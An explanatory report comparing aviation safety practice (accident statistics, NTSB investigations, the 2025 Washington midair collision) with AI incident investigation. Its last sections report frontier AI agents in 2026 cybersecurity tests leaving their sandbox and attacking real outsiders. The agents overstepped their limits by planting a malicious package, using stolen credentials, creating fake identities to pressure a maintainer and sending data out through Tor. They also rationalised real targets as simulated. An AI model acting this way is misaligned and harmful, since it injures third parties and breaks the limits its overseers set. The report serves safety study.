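# Lessons from aviation safety for AI safety: incident investigation, mandated inspection and redundancy

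## What made flying safe, and why people compare AI with it

Aviation safety is the work of preventing aircraft accidents and limiting the harm when they happen. Fatal crashes were routine in the years after the First World War, but by 2016 scheduled US airlines had gone six years in a row without a death. Artificial intelligence has no comparable record, and several writers on its risks have proposed borrowing aviation's methods.

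In aviation, an accident is an event that kills or seriously injures someone or badly damages the aircraft, and an incident is a less serious event that affected safety or could have. Writers on AI use "incident" for both.

### The accident record

Downer (2017), in *Book Review*, reports 51 fatal commercial accidents in 1929, roughly one for every million miles flown. He calculates that the same rate today would mean more than 7,000 fatal crashes a year, or almost twenty a day. The early counts are uncertain. James Gattuso, writing for the Mackinac Center in 2003, gave 24 fatal accidents for the same year but also put the rate at one accident per million miles, so the rate is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

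Later American figures are more reliable. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Table 2-9* lists 17 fatal accidents on US airlines in 1960 over 1.13 billion aircraft-miles, or one per 66 million miles. It lists 15 fatal accidents from 2002 to 2010 over about 70 billion miles, or one per 4.7 billion.

Two more figures are often cited, and they measure very different things. In *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety*, Higgins, who studies air safety at the University of North Dakota, puts the death toll of all civil aviation worldwide since the Wright brothers at about 185,000. Higgins also puts the risk of dying as a passenger on a US airline at less than 1 in 98 million. This second figure covers only a few years and is presumably the risk per trip. It appears to predate the January 2025 collision near Washington, which killed all 64 people aboard a US airliner.

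The newest worldwide figures come from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, which published its numbers in July 2026, and from IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association. Their counting rules differ, but both include only aeroplanes with a maximum take-off weight of at least about 5,700 kg, which leaves out most private flying.

| Worldwide, 2025 | ICAO | IATA |
|---|---|---|
| Flights covered | Scheduled commercial flights | Commercial passenger and cargo flights, including charters and repositioning flights |
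| Accidents | 85 | 51 |
| Accidents per million flights | 2.2 | 1.32 |
| Fatal accidents | 4 | 8 |
| Deaths | 387, including people on the ground | 394, on board only |

IATA's total is lower mainly because IATA counts a non-fatal event only if it involves major structural damage, with a cost threshold of $1 million or a tenth of the aircraft's value. A passenger breaking a leg in turbulence does not count. IATA's count of fatal accidents is higher, presumably because it covers more kinds of flight.

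By ICAO's count, accidents fell in 2025 but deaths rose from 296 to 387. Most of the deaths came from one crash. An Air India Boeing 787 lost power after take-off from Ahmedabad on 12 June, killing 260 people, 19 of them on the ground, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Fatal accidents are now so rare that a single one can change a year's death toll sharply, so averages over several years are more informative. IATA's figures show one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. In 1959, when far fewer people flew, there were 28 fatal accidents and 625 passenger deaths, according to international figures printed in 1960 by The Press, a New Zealand newspaper.

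Aviation's good safety record varies widely by region. Airlines registered in Africa averaged 9.37 accidents per million flights from 2021 to 2025, about 50 times the average of 0.18 for those registered in North Asia.

### Five practices

The practices below appear roughly in the order in which they became organised parts of the industry, though testing is as old as the aeroplane.

In 1926, the US Congress made the Department of Commerce responsible for investigating why aircraft crashed. Investigators reconstruct the conditions that led to an accident and propose changes to prevent similar ones. For example, cockpits have landing-gear alarms because pilots used to forget to lower the wheels.

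Certification and inspection began under the same law, the Air Commerce Act, which provided for licensing pilots and certifying aircraft. The regulator approves a design before it may carry passengers (type certification), and inspectors then keep checking the factories, the airlines and the aircraft. The industry had asked for this because, according to the FAA's history, industry leaders believed aeroplanes would never reach their commercial potential unless the government raised safety standards.

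Redundancy means arranging spare elements so that one can fail without the whole system failing. In September 1933, a Douglas crew shut down one of the new DC-1's two engines during the take-off run, climbed to 8,000 feet and completed the flight on the other.

Testing exposes parts and whole aircraft to harsh conditions before passengers depend on them, so that failures happen on the ground or with only a test crew aboard.

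Shared reporting came last. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report mistakes and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not), and airlines pool what they learn. In the United States, they do this through bodies such as the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, founded in 1997. The timing makes sense because, as Downer points out, an industry has fewer accidents to learn from as it gets safer, so it eventually has to find lessons elsewhere.

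It is hard to say how much each practice contributed, because they overlapped and aircraft were improving at the same time. Gattuso observed that the long decline in accidents continued at about the same pace after 1978, when Congress lifted controls on fares and routes. Those controls were economic, so his comparison does not test the safety rules, but such a steady decline makes it difficult to credit any single reform.

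### Who does what

Four parties share the work of keeping flying safe. The manufacturer designs and builds the aircraft and must show the regulator that the design is safe. The airline flies it, maintains it and trains the crews. In the United States, the regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft and airlines, licenses pilots, enforces the safety rules and runs air traffic control. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, investigates every civil aviation accident in the country, determines the probable cause and issues safety recommendations.

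Congress took decades to separate the accident investigator from the regulator. From 1940 the Civil Aeronautics Board both wrote safety rules and investigated accidents. In 1967 Congress created the NTSB but placed it within the Department of Transportation, alongside the FAA. Congress removed it from the department in 1974, reasoning that an investigator had to be "totally separate and independent" from every other agency, a phrase quoted in the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. This independence matters because an accident may expose a fault in the government's own oversight.

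In January 2024, a panel filling an unused door opening blew out of Alaska Airlines flight 1282, a Boeing 737-9, as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries. The NTSB found that four bolts meant to hold the panel were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. It attributed the accident to Boeing's failure to adequately train, guide and supervise its factory workers, and listed the FAA's ineffective surveillance of Boeing as a contributing factor. It then sent recommendations to Boeing and the FAA.

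The NTSB cannot order anyone to adopt its recommendations. Across all forms of transport, recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations the board has closed, which is a high rate for voluntary advice. But the aviation regulator, the FAA, does not always follow them. After an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing all 67 people aboard, the board made a long list of recommendations to the FAA. In September 2026, the board judged 11 of the agency's 33 responses unacceptable, as Ryan reported in *NTSB* (2026).

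Some writers on AI consider this division of labour the most useful lesson from aviation. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on AI governance, warns that without it, operators tend to suppress incident reports and regulators tend to politicise them.

### Frontier models, agents and transcripts

The AI systems in question are general-purpose, a term that *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses for systems that can do a wide variety of tasks, such as writing text, producing images or programming. A frontier model is one of the most capable of these at a given time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train these systems on enormous amounts of text and other data. A computer adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its output is good, and further rounds of training refine the result. No engineer writes the rules the finished model will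 follow, and its abilities can be uneven. Bengio and colleagues describe systems that answer expert-level science questions but struggle to count the objects in a picture.

A chatbot in its simplest form takes a question and returns an answer. An AI agent is a model set up to carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line (a window for typing instructions to a computer). It chooses each action based on the result of the last, so small mistakes can build on one another. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing them, stresses that the same agent may succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. An agent that succeeds three times in four, for instance, will succeed on three runs in a row only about 42% of the time.

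A transcript is the stored record of such a run: the model's inputs, its written reasoning, and each tool call and its result. Anyone would want it first after a failure, but it does not answer every question. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that ends by telling a customer that a flight is booked. Somebody still has to check the airline's database to find out whether the booking exists.

### The case for copying the airlines

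Higgins gives the most favourable version of the comparison. He thinks the AI industry resembles aviation in its early, much deadlier years, because each company works on safety alone and mostly reacts after something goes wrong. By his account, US airlines left that stage when they agreed with the government and the unions not to compete on safety. Airlines don't advertise that they crash less than their rivals, and they pool data from every flight, so an analyst can notice that approaches to a runway are getting too fast or badly lined up before anyone has an accident there. Staff also send in anonymous reports and aren't punished for doing so.

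Higgins proposes building the same thing for AI. Companies, regulators and academics would meet in a joint body modelled on the airlines' safety team. Every AI product would have a button for reporting false or unsafe answers, and the reports would go to both the company and the joint body. Analysts would also pool data from the systems themselves and search it for early signs of trouble. Higgins acknowledges that this may not be the ultimate solution.

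The button is an appealing idea, partly because it could be introduced without any new science. But it can record only what users notice. Aviation has the same problem with near misses. In Downer's example, a controller who almost confuses two flights' call signs may never realise how close they came to doing so. Higgins also has fairly contained uses of AI in mind, such as self-driving cars, hiring and loan decisions. When an agent works unattended for hours, there may be nobody watching to press the button.

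Others had compared AI with aviation before him. The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?*, from 2022, proposed a confidential database where AI professionals could raise concerns, and licences for the people who build and operate AI systems. It also recommended teamwork training of the kind airlines adopted after a plane ran out of fuel near Portland in 1978, when the crew had failed to make the problem clear to the captain. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has drawn a parallel with the turbojet engine.

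Part of the attraction is that AI policy has a timing problem. Bengio and colleagues call it the "evidence dilemma": capabilities grow quickly while evidence about the risks arrives slowly, so governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, and governments that wait may leave people exposed. Aviation seems to offer a tested way of turning evidence into rules. Whether it suits AI depends on some differences between the two technologies:

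- An airliner design stays in service for decades, while AI companies bring out new frontier models within months.
- AI models may behave differently when someone is testing them. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so that dangerous abilities could escape notice before release.
- People can misuse AI on purpose, for fraud or cyberattacks, say. Aviation has deliberate attacks too, but it treats them as a matter of security, which in the United States has belonged to a separate agency since 2002.
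- A crash harms the people on board and whoever is underneath. By early 2026 at least 700 million people were using the leading AI systems every week, and one faulty model can reach a great many of them at once.

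## How an air accident is investigated

Countries investigate air accidents under common rules set out in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The country where the accident happened leads the investigation, so Indonesia and Ethiopia ran the inquiries into the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The airline's home country and the countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft may each send a representative, according to ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*.

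### Prevention, not blame

The current edition of ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024) makes preventing accidents and incidents the sole objective of an investigation. The rule continues, as worded in SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022): "It is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability." US regulations contain a similar rule.

The main reason is that investigators need people to admit what they did, and a mechanic who expects his words to be read out in court has good reason to keep quiet.

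Some legal protections support the rule. Under Annex 13, the investigating country must not release cockpit recordings, witness statements or medical records for other purposes, unless a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to future investigations. US federal law bars the NTSB from releasing cockpit audio, so the board publishes written transcripts. It also bars anyone from using the board's final report as evidence in a civil suit for damages.

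These protections have gaps. The investigators' factual reports are public, and courts can admit them as evidence. If the event turns out to be a crime, the FBI or local police take over. Some countries run criminal cases alongside the safety inquiry. French courts tried Airbus and Air France for manslaughter over flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009.

### The steps of an investigation

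The NTSB describes the stages of an investigation in *The Investigative Process*, though they overlap in practice. The midair collision near Washington on 29 January 2025 shows how they work. An Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet operated by PSA Airlines collided at 8:48 p.m. The NTSB learned of the collision at about 9 p.m., and its team responded the next day.

The NTSB keeps specialists, called the Go Team, on a duty rota to investigate accidents. Each one handles a single subject, such as engines, weather or air traffic control. The human performance specialist looks at fatigue, medical history, training and workload. The team usually works from a hotel near the site and meets every evening. NTSB guidance (2024) bars journalists and the parties' lawyers from those meetings.

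Next, investigators secure the wreckage and the recorders. In Washington, Navy salvage crews and Army engineers surveyed the river with sonar and divers. They recovered more than 90% of the jet, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), and the wreckage went to a secured hangar. About two feet of the helicopter's tail rotor blade was still embedded in the jet's rear fuselage.

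The board has about 400 employees and well over a thousand aviation cases a year, so it borrows experts from the organisations involved, which it calls parties. The FAA is a party by law, and the board chooses the rest. The Washington investigation had 13 parties, including the airline, the Army, the helicopter's manufacturer, and the pilots' and controllers' unions.

This creates a conflict of interest, because the people who know an aircraft best often work for the company with the most to lose. The NTSB manages it with a few rules, set out in *The Party System*. Parties may send technical experts but no lawyers. The parties help to gather the facts and check the factual reports, but take no part in the analysis. They can still propose their own findings, which the board makes public. These rules limit the parties' influence over the conclusions more than over which facts come to light.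 RAND's *Safety in the Skies*, a study of the NTSB's methods, recommended strengthening the party process.

The specialists then reconstruct the sequence of events and test possible explanations, often with simulations. Staff write a draft report. In a major case, the board's members, whom the president appoints, vote in public on the findings, the probable cause and the safety recommendations. Afterwards, staff track what each recipient of a recommendation does and grade its replies.

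### Flight recorders

An airliner carries two recorders. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, speed and control positions. The cockpit voice recorder stores the crew's conversation, their radio calls and any alarms. The jet at Washington had a data recorder designed to hold at least 25 hours and a voice recorder designed to hold two hours.

Regulators made flight recorders compulsory because a crash often kills everyone who could explain it. While helping to investigate the de Havilland Comet crashes of the 1950s, the Australian scientist David Warren thought of recording cockpit speech. In 1960 an airliner crashed off Mackay, in Queensland, killing all 29 people aboard, and the inquiry could not establish the cause. The judge recommended that airliners carry recorders, and Australia made them compulsory. The United States had begun requiring data recorders on high-flying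 airliners in 1958 and added voice recorders in the 1960s.

Recorders can partly fail. Some water got into the helicopter's recorder, but investigators still recovered about 13 hours of flight data and two hours of audio. The recorder was not designed to store the time or the helicopter's position. It should have logged each press of the radio's transmit button, but that data was missing. To work out the timing, investigators identified the moment of impact from the rotor speed and acceleration data and matched it to the impact on the jet's recorder.

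Sometimes the recording no longer exists. After the door panel blew out of the Alaska Airlines 737 in January 2024, nobody stopped the voice recorder in time, and its two-hour loop recorded over the accident. Congress ordered a move to 25-hour voice recorders that year. When an aircraft sinks in deep water, the recorders may be intact but out of reach. Searchers took nearly two years to find the wreckage of Air France 447 (Searle, 2025, *Timely Accident Reports Strengthen Aviation Safety*). That inquiry ended in 2012 and led to changes in aircraft parts, pilot training and the recorders themselves. Malaysia's investigators reported on flight MH370 in 2018 without the recorders or most of the aircraft, and they could not determine why it disappeared.

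### The collision near Washington

American Airlines flight 5342 was arriving from Wichita with 64 people aboard. The helicopter's crew of three were on a training flight for the pilot's annual evaluation with night vision goggles. They were following Helicopter Route 4, which runs down the Potomac and passes beneath the approach to runway 33 at Reagan National Airport. One controller was handling both aeroplanes and helicopters on separate radio frequencies, so the two crews could hear the controller but not each other.

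| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 5 minutes | The controller asks the jet's crew to switch from runway 1 to runway 33, and they agree |
| About 2 minutes | The controller tells the helicopter crew about the jet; the instructor pilot reports it in sight and offers to keep clear of it by eye |
| 26 seconds | A conflict alarm activates in the tower |
| 20 seconds | The controller asks the helicopter crew if they can see the jet, then tells them to pass behind it |
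| 19 seconds | The jet's collision warning system announces "Traffic, traffic" |
| About 1 second | The jet's pilots see the helicopter |

There were several chances to prevent the collision, and the NTSB worked out why each one failed.

The helicopter crew probably never identified the right aircraft. The jet was about 6.5 nautical miles away when the controller first mentioned it, and it was one of five sets of lights approaching in the dark. The controller said it was "circling" to runway 33, but poor radio reception cut out that word. Later, a helicopter pilot pressed the transmit button for 0.8 seconds and blocked the words telling the crew to pass behind the jet.

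The controller was overloaded. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy's (2026) Senate testimony as NTSB chair, describes 29 radio transmissions between him and the aircraft in the last two minutes before the collision, when he was responsible for as many as 12 aircraft. He had felt "a little overwhelmed" earlier with ten. The supervisor had not given the helicopters their own controller, although the tower had enough people on duty to do so. The alarm was little help because it was the same for mild and severe conflicts and could be heard during 18 of the controllers' transmissions in the previous half hour.

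The jet's warning system worked as designed. Close to the ground, it alerts pilots to nearby traffic but gives no instructions for avoiding it. The pilots were also busy with a difficult turn onto a short runway at night.

Finally, the helicopter was above the route's published maximum altitude when the two aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The Army had not made sure that its pilots knew how much error was allowed in a barometric altimeter. Most of the Army pilots investigators interviewed also wrongly believed that staying at or below the route's published altitudes would keep them clear of airliners.

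Investigators ruled out many other explanations, including fatigue, mechanical failure, weather and unqualified crews.

### From pilot error to contributing factors

The helicopter crew said they could see the jet and promised to avoid it, then flew into it. The board listed their failure among the causes, but it put the FAA first, for placing a helicopter route so close to a runway approach, failing to review the route regularly and failing to act on warnings. It also blamed an air traffic system that relied too heavily on pilots avoiding each other by eye.

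There had been many warnings. In June 2022, a team checking the tower's compliance found 33 faults by the second day and suspended the check to help the staff fix them. One specialist on the team said he had never seen so many. In June 2023, inspectors saw helicopters flying underneath the final approach path. A scheduling tool that would have smoothed the flow of arrivals had gone unused at the regional control centre for at least ten years, which the FAA attributed to its budget and other priorities.

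In a statement attached to the final report, Homendy argued that human error in a complex system "isn't a cause; it's a consequence." She drew on researchers such as James Reason and Nancy Leveson, who study how accidents arise from weaknesses across an organisation. She also repeated a saying, which a former FAA accident chief had learned from NTSB investigators, that finding the human error is the start of an investigation.

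The argument for this approach is that a verdict of pilot error leaves little to fix. If the Army had only retrained one crew, the next crew would have flown the same route with the same radios and altimeters. Homendy gave the example of an Amtrak train that hit a truck at a crossing in Mendon, Missouri, in 2022. Investigators found that the crossing's design made it hard for drivers to see approaching trains, and the state could then address 49 other crossings as well.

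For the same reason, investigators have become wary of naming a single root cause, meaning one condition that explains the accident. In this case, changes to the route, the controller's workload, the radios or the warning systems might each have prevented the accident. The board named several causes and five groups of contributing factors, including heavy airline scheduling and poor sharing of safety data.

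The approach has drawbacks. The NTSB made 74 findings in this case, and a list that long does not make clear which matter most. The approach can also make responsibility harder to assign, though in this case the board was quite direct about the FAA's. Homendy credits the change in thinking with making flying safer. That is plausible, but the accident record cannot prove it because so many other things improved over the same period.

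### What became of the recommendations

The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) reports that the board made 50 recommendations. The board sent 33 to the FAA, eight to the Army and nine to four other bodies.

The board acted on the most urgent problem before issuing its final report. On 11 March 2025 it asked the FAA to close part of Route 4 whenever aircraft were using runway 33. Three days later the FAA removed that stretch of the route from its charts altogether, and the board recorded that this went further than its request.

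Progress on cockpit traffic displays has been much slower. Aircraft near busy airports generally have to broadcast their position through a system called ADS-B Out. The matching receiver, ADS-B In, shows pilots the traffic around them and can sound a warning, but the FAA does not require it. NTSB simulations showed that ADS-B In could have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision, 40 seconds earlier than the warning they got, and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before the collision.

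The helicopter crew's 48 seconds of warning would have come from a traffic app on tablets they already had access to. But their helmets could not receive the app's audio, and Army pilots did not watch the tablets when flying low because the flying was too demanding. The jet had no ADS-B In receiver, and no approved product existed for that model. Homendy told senators that the accident would not have happened if the jet had carried one. She is probably right that a minute's notice would have been enough, but the simulations could show only when a warning would have sounded, not how the pilots would have responded.

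Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested another remedy for the board by simulating a newer collision avoidance system that could give pilots instructions down to 300 feet. The risk of a near collision fell by more than 90%, assuming pilots obeyed within five seconds.

Cost is one objection to requiring ADS-B In. The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation* reports that some House members worried about the burden on private pilots. Homendy replied that portable receivers cost as little as $400. Fitting the system to an airliner costs about $50,000. Todd Inman, another board member, supports the technology but doubts that airlines can adopt it quickly. He noted that no suitable equipment is available for many older regional jets, and that attackers can jam or fake the signals. Congress ordered the FAA to develop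 an ADS-B In rule in 2012 and repealed the order in 2018.

In September 2026, the board labelled 11 of the FAA's 33 responses "unacceptable". Shepardson (2026), in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*, explains that the board uses this label for refusals, but also when an agency acts too slowly or offers an alternative that would not solve the problem. The FAA had not said whether it would write a rule on ADS-B In. Its head, Bryan Bedford, had said in July that the agency could act without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers.

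Congress has come close to giving that direction. In December 2025, the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would require ADS-B In, but the bill fell one vote short of the two-thirds it needed under a fast-track procedure in the House. House leaders wrote a rival bill, the ALERT Act. In a February letter, Homendy, Graham and colleagues (2026) declined to support it because it left out many of the board's recommendations, including the ADS-B In requirement. After the sponsors revised the bill, the board agreed that it would address the recommendations, and the House passed it 396 to 10 in April.

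Negotiators announced a final compromise on 7 December 2026. It sets a 2031 deadline for ADS-B In, according to Walsh's *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (2026). It would also stop the military from using an exemption for sensitive missions to fly routine trips without broadcasting its position, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026). Neither chamber had voted on the deal when leaders announced it, so ADS-B In was still optional more than 22 months after the collision. Leaders expected to attach the deal to a larger year-end package, according to ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026).

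Delay is the main weakness of a system in which the investigator can only recommend changes. The NTSB first called for collision avoidance systems in all civil aircraft after a midair collision in Indiana in 1969. After two later crashes, American Airlines flight 587 in 2001 and Colgan Air flight 3407 in 2009, it issued 40 recommendations and closed 13 of those addressed to the FAA after finding the agency's response unacceptable.

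There is still a reasonable case for keeping the board's role advisory. If investigators wrote the rules, they would eventually have to investigate accidents that those rules had helped cause.

### Late and missing reports

Annex 13 calls for a preliminary report within 30 days and a final report within 12 months if possible. If the final report takes longer, investigators are supposed to publish an update on each anniversary of the accident.

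Searle, IATA's director of safety, wrote in September 2025 that 43% of investigations into accidents from 2018 to 2023 had not produced a final report. These unfinished investigations covered 12 fatal accidents that had killed 242 people. Some of the missing reports may have come out since.

Even well-funded investigators find the timetable hard to meet. The NTSB aims to finish within 12 to 24 months, which is slower than the international target. In the Washington investigation, its preliminary report took 41 days, but the board approved the final report two days before the accident's first anniversary.

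Governments usually blame a shortage of staff or money, and Searle suspects that politics is sometimes a reason too. He does not accept a lack of resources as an excuse, because a country that cannot do the work itself can ask for technical advice or delegate the investigation.

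## How AI incidents have been investigated

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Within two weeks, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had also disclosed incidents. All the incidents happened during cybersecurity tests and affected outsiders not involved in the tests.

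Most of these tests followed a format called "capture the flag", in which an agent must break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Attacking a computer was part of the assignment, so the investigators had to work out why the agents attacked the wrong ones, and whether the agents had enough evidence to realize this.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which one of its Claude models could have reached the internet, and within two days found three incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes them. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the tests, had left a connection open.

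- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with almost the same name. It attacked the company in four separate runs and downloaded user data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- An internal research model lost contact with its assigned target, searched for others and broke into an unrelated company's system. It stopped after recognising a real company's name.

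Anthropic initially reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Unlike an air crash, which leaves wreckage, these incidents might have stayed unknown if nobody had searched for them.

The search also missed a set of runs with internet access, which Anthropic found in August while assembling transcripts for an outside investigator. In one of these runs, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but the command for doing so did not work. During the same run, it broke into a third party's machine.

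Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A filter flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. The result is fairly reassuring, but it depends on one Anthropic model recognising misconduct by others.

Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the model during a test). It said the models had attacked real systems because they believed these were part of the exercise. In September it identified two faults in the models themselves. They showed biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task. Anthropic conceded that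 it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they had written.

Air accident investigators had to learn to look beyond the pilot's error. Anthropic came close to the opposite mistake in its first report, where it found a fault in the set-up and largely cleared the model. It published this explanation only a week after starting the search. The NTSB's slower process makes it less likely that an explanation will later be reversed.

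### The UK institute's incident

AISI's investigation began with a security alert. On 28 July, its staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped all the test runs within an hour.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models. In 10 of the runs, AISI counted a total of 19 actions that agents took outside the limits of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

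In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages that later agents found and used. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

AISI had switched on internet access deliberately, to see what the models could do under realistic conditions. Its explanation resembles the NTSB's lists of contributing factors:

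- The agent kept searching for a way to complete the task, including routes that involved deceiving people.
- The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it look impossible to solve within the rules.
- AISI had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models became more capable, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran.
- Nobody had told the agent to leave outsiders alone, because such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with safety training.

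No single factor fully explains what happened. Some runs went wrong even though the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly. AISI also found that human caution was the main reason the damage was limited. The maintainer was suspicious, and a member of the public opened the code only inside an isolated environment. AISI acknowledged that several attempts had come close to succeeding.

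### Reading the reasoning and asking questions

Frontier models write out their reasoning between actions, which researchers call the chain of thought. This record is a little like a cockpit voice recorder, while the log of commands and results is more like a flight data recorder.

Anthropic started by reading the model's reasoning in the Mythos 5 transcript, which runs to almost 1,900 actions. Early on, the model wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. When security scanners installed the package, the model described them as part of the exercise.

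To test whether the evidence was really that ambiguous, Anthropic showed each result from the run separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of the results pointed to real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion only three times, or after about 1% of its actions. The comparison is not quite fair, because Anthropic asked the copies directly and nobody had asked the original. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the model could recognise the evidence and that the run had skewed its interpretation.

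The main limit of this method is that a model doesn't write down everything that influences its actions, and the reasons it does write down may not be the actual ones.

Investigators can also cut the transcript off at a chosen point, insert a question and collect many answers from the model. Shortly after Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. By action 250 the figure had dropped to about 15%, although the evidence had not weakened.

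The wording of a question also affects the answer. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of answers normally and in 27% when the question described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read, though Anthropic cautions that this effect was not large. Aviation investigators keep witness interviews confidential to encourage similar candor. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of its answers that it had permission to attack the real company, but when Anthropic then asked who had given that permission, it admitted every time that it had none.

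Human witnesses also contradict themselves. Investigators can at least ask a model the same question hundreds of times and measure how much its answers vary, but they still can't tell which answer, if any, reflects what caused the original action.

### Changing the evidence and running it again

Resampling means running a model many times from a chosen point in a transcript, often after editing the evidence it sees, to check whether it acts differently. Investigators might add a warning or replace a real company's name with an invented one. In longer replays, a second model simulates the result of each command, so that no command reaches a real system.

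Investigators can restore an AI agent to a moment before the incident, add a warning and count how often the agent stops over repeated runs. Crash investigators have no such experiment. The NTSB, for example, could not replay the Washington collision with an earlier warning to see what the pilots would have done.

| Model | Change to the transcript | What happened in the replays |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger hints that the internet is real | Statements that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but out-of-bounds actions stayed at about 45% |
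| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the host is live on the public internet | Uploads by the original route fell to zero, though 22% of replays involved looking for a simulated way to upload |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the task's limits just before the next step | It stopped in 90% of replays |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder three steps earlier | It stopped in 40% |
| Opus 4.7 | A registration record showing that the company is real | Almost no change: it kept interacting with the company in about two-thirds of replays |
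| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access is not permitted | Interaction fell to about 23%, nearly all of it only reading data |

These results separate two failures that look alike from the outside. Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real but did not check whether it had permission. Hints that the situation was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote but not what it did. The reminder had much less effect once the model had taken a few more steps of its own, which suggests that the model tended to continue a course of action simply because it had started.

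Resampling also undercut the most hopeful part of the July report. Anthropic had noted that the research model, the newest of the three, stopped by itself when it realised its target was real. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It might still have stopped later if it had a new chance of stopping at each step, but Anthropic could not tell whether that was the case.

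In one experiment, Anthropic gave the research model a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty. In every replay from the point where its target went down, the model used the command within four turns, which suggests a simple remedy. This makes the January case look worse, because the agent there tried to give up and the command failed.

Resampling has its own weaknesses. By the time a replay starts, the transcript may already contain a lot of bad behaviour, and the model may be continuing the pattern. Imitation results are never perfect. Anthropic also used other models to classify the outcomes, because there were too many for people to check, so it puts more trust in differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

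### Looking inside the model

Anthropic also tried interpretability, in this case reading the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. One tool turns activations into short written descriptions. Another measures how closely the activations resemble the pattern that usually comes before a particular word, such as "probably".

Mythos 5 explicitly described its environment as simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these, the first tool's description indicated that the environment was real. The second tool detected slightly more uncertainty than the written text expressed.

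Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the first tool can invent things or state the obvious. Some descriptions of the model's answers to questions included the phrase "building a justification", which sounds damning, but the model was writing an argument at the time. Engineers examining a broken bolt can use a well-tested theory of how metal fails, but nobody has a comparable theory for activations yet. These readings can therefore support a conclusion that other methods have reached but can't establish one.

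### Rebuilding the situation

The last method is to build a new test with the same features as the incident and run it from the beginning. Anthropic created simulated exercises that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted limits. It counted a run as severe if the model faked an identity, planted malicious code, deceived someone or broke into an outside system. Mythos 5 did at least one of these in 82% of runs, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%.

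The rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because another AI model ran the exercises and tried to provoke bad behaviour. A more serious problem is that in every run with a severe action, the model had correctly stated that something about the situation was fake. A model that attacks a simulation it has correctly identified may behave better in the real world, or it may mistake the real world for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did.

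Anthropic also rebuilt a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of Anthropic's released models carried it out, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained towards reward hacking (getting a good score by unintended means) did so in 38% of runs. This is useful evidence about causes because the investigators changed the training and saw the behaviour appear.

### The search for a cause in training

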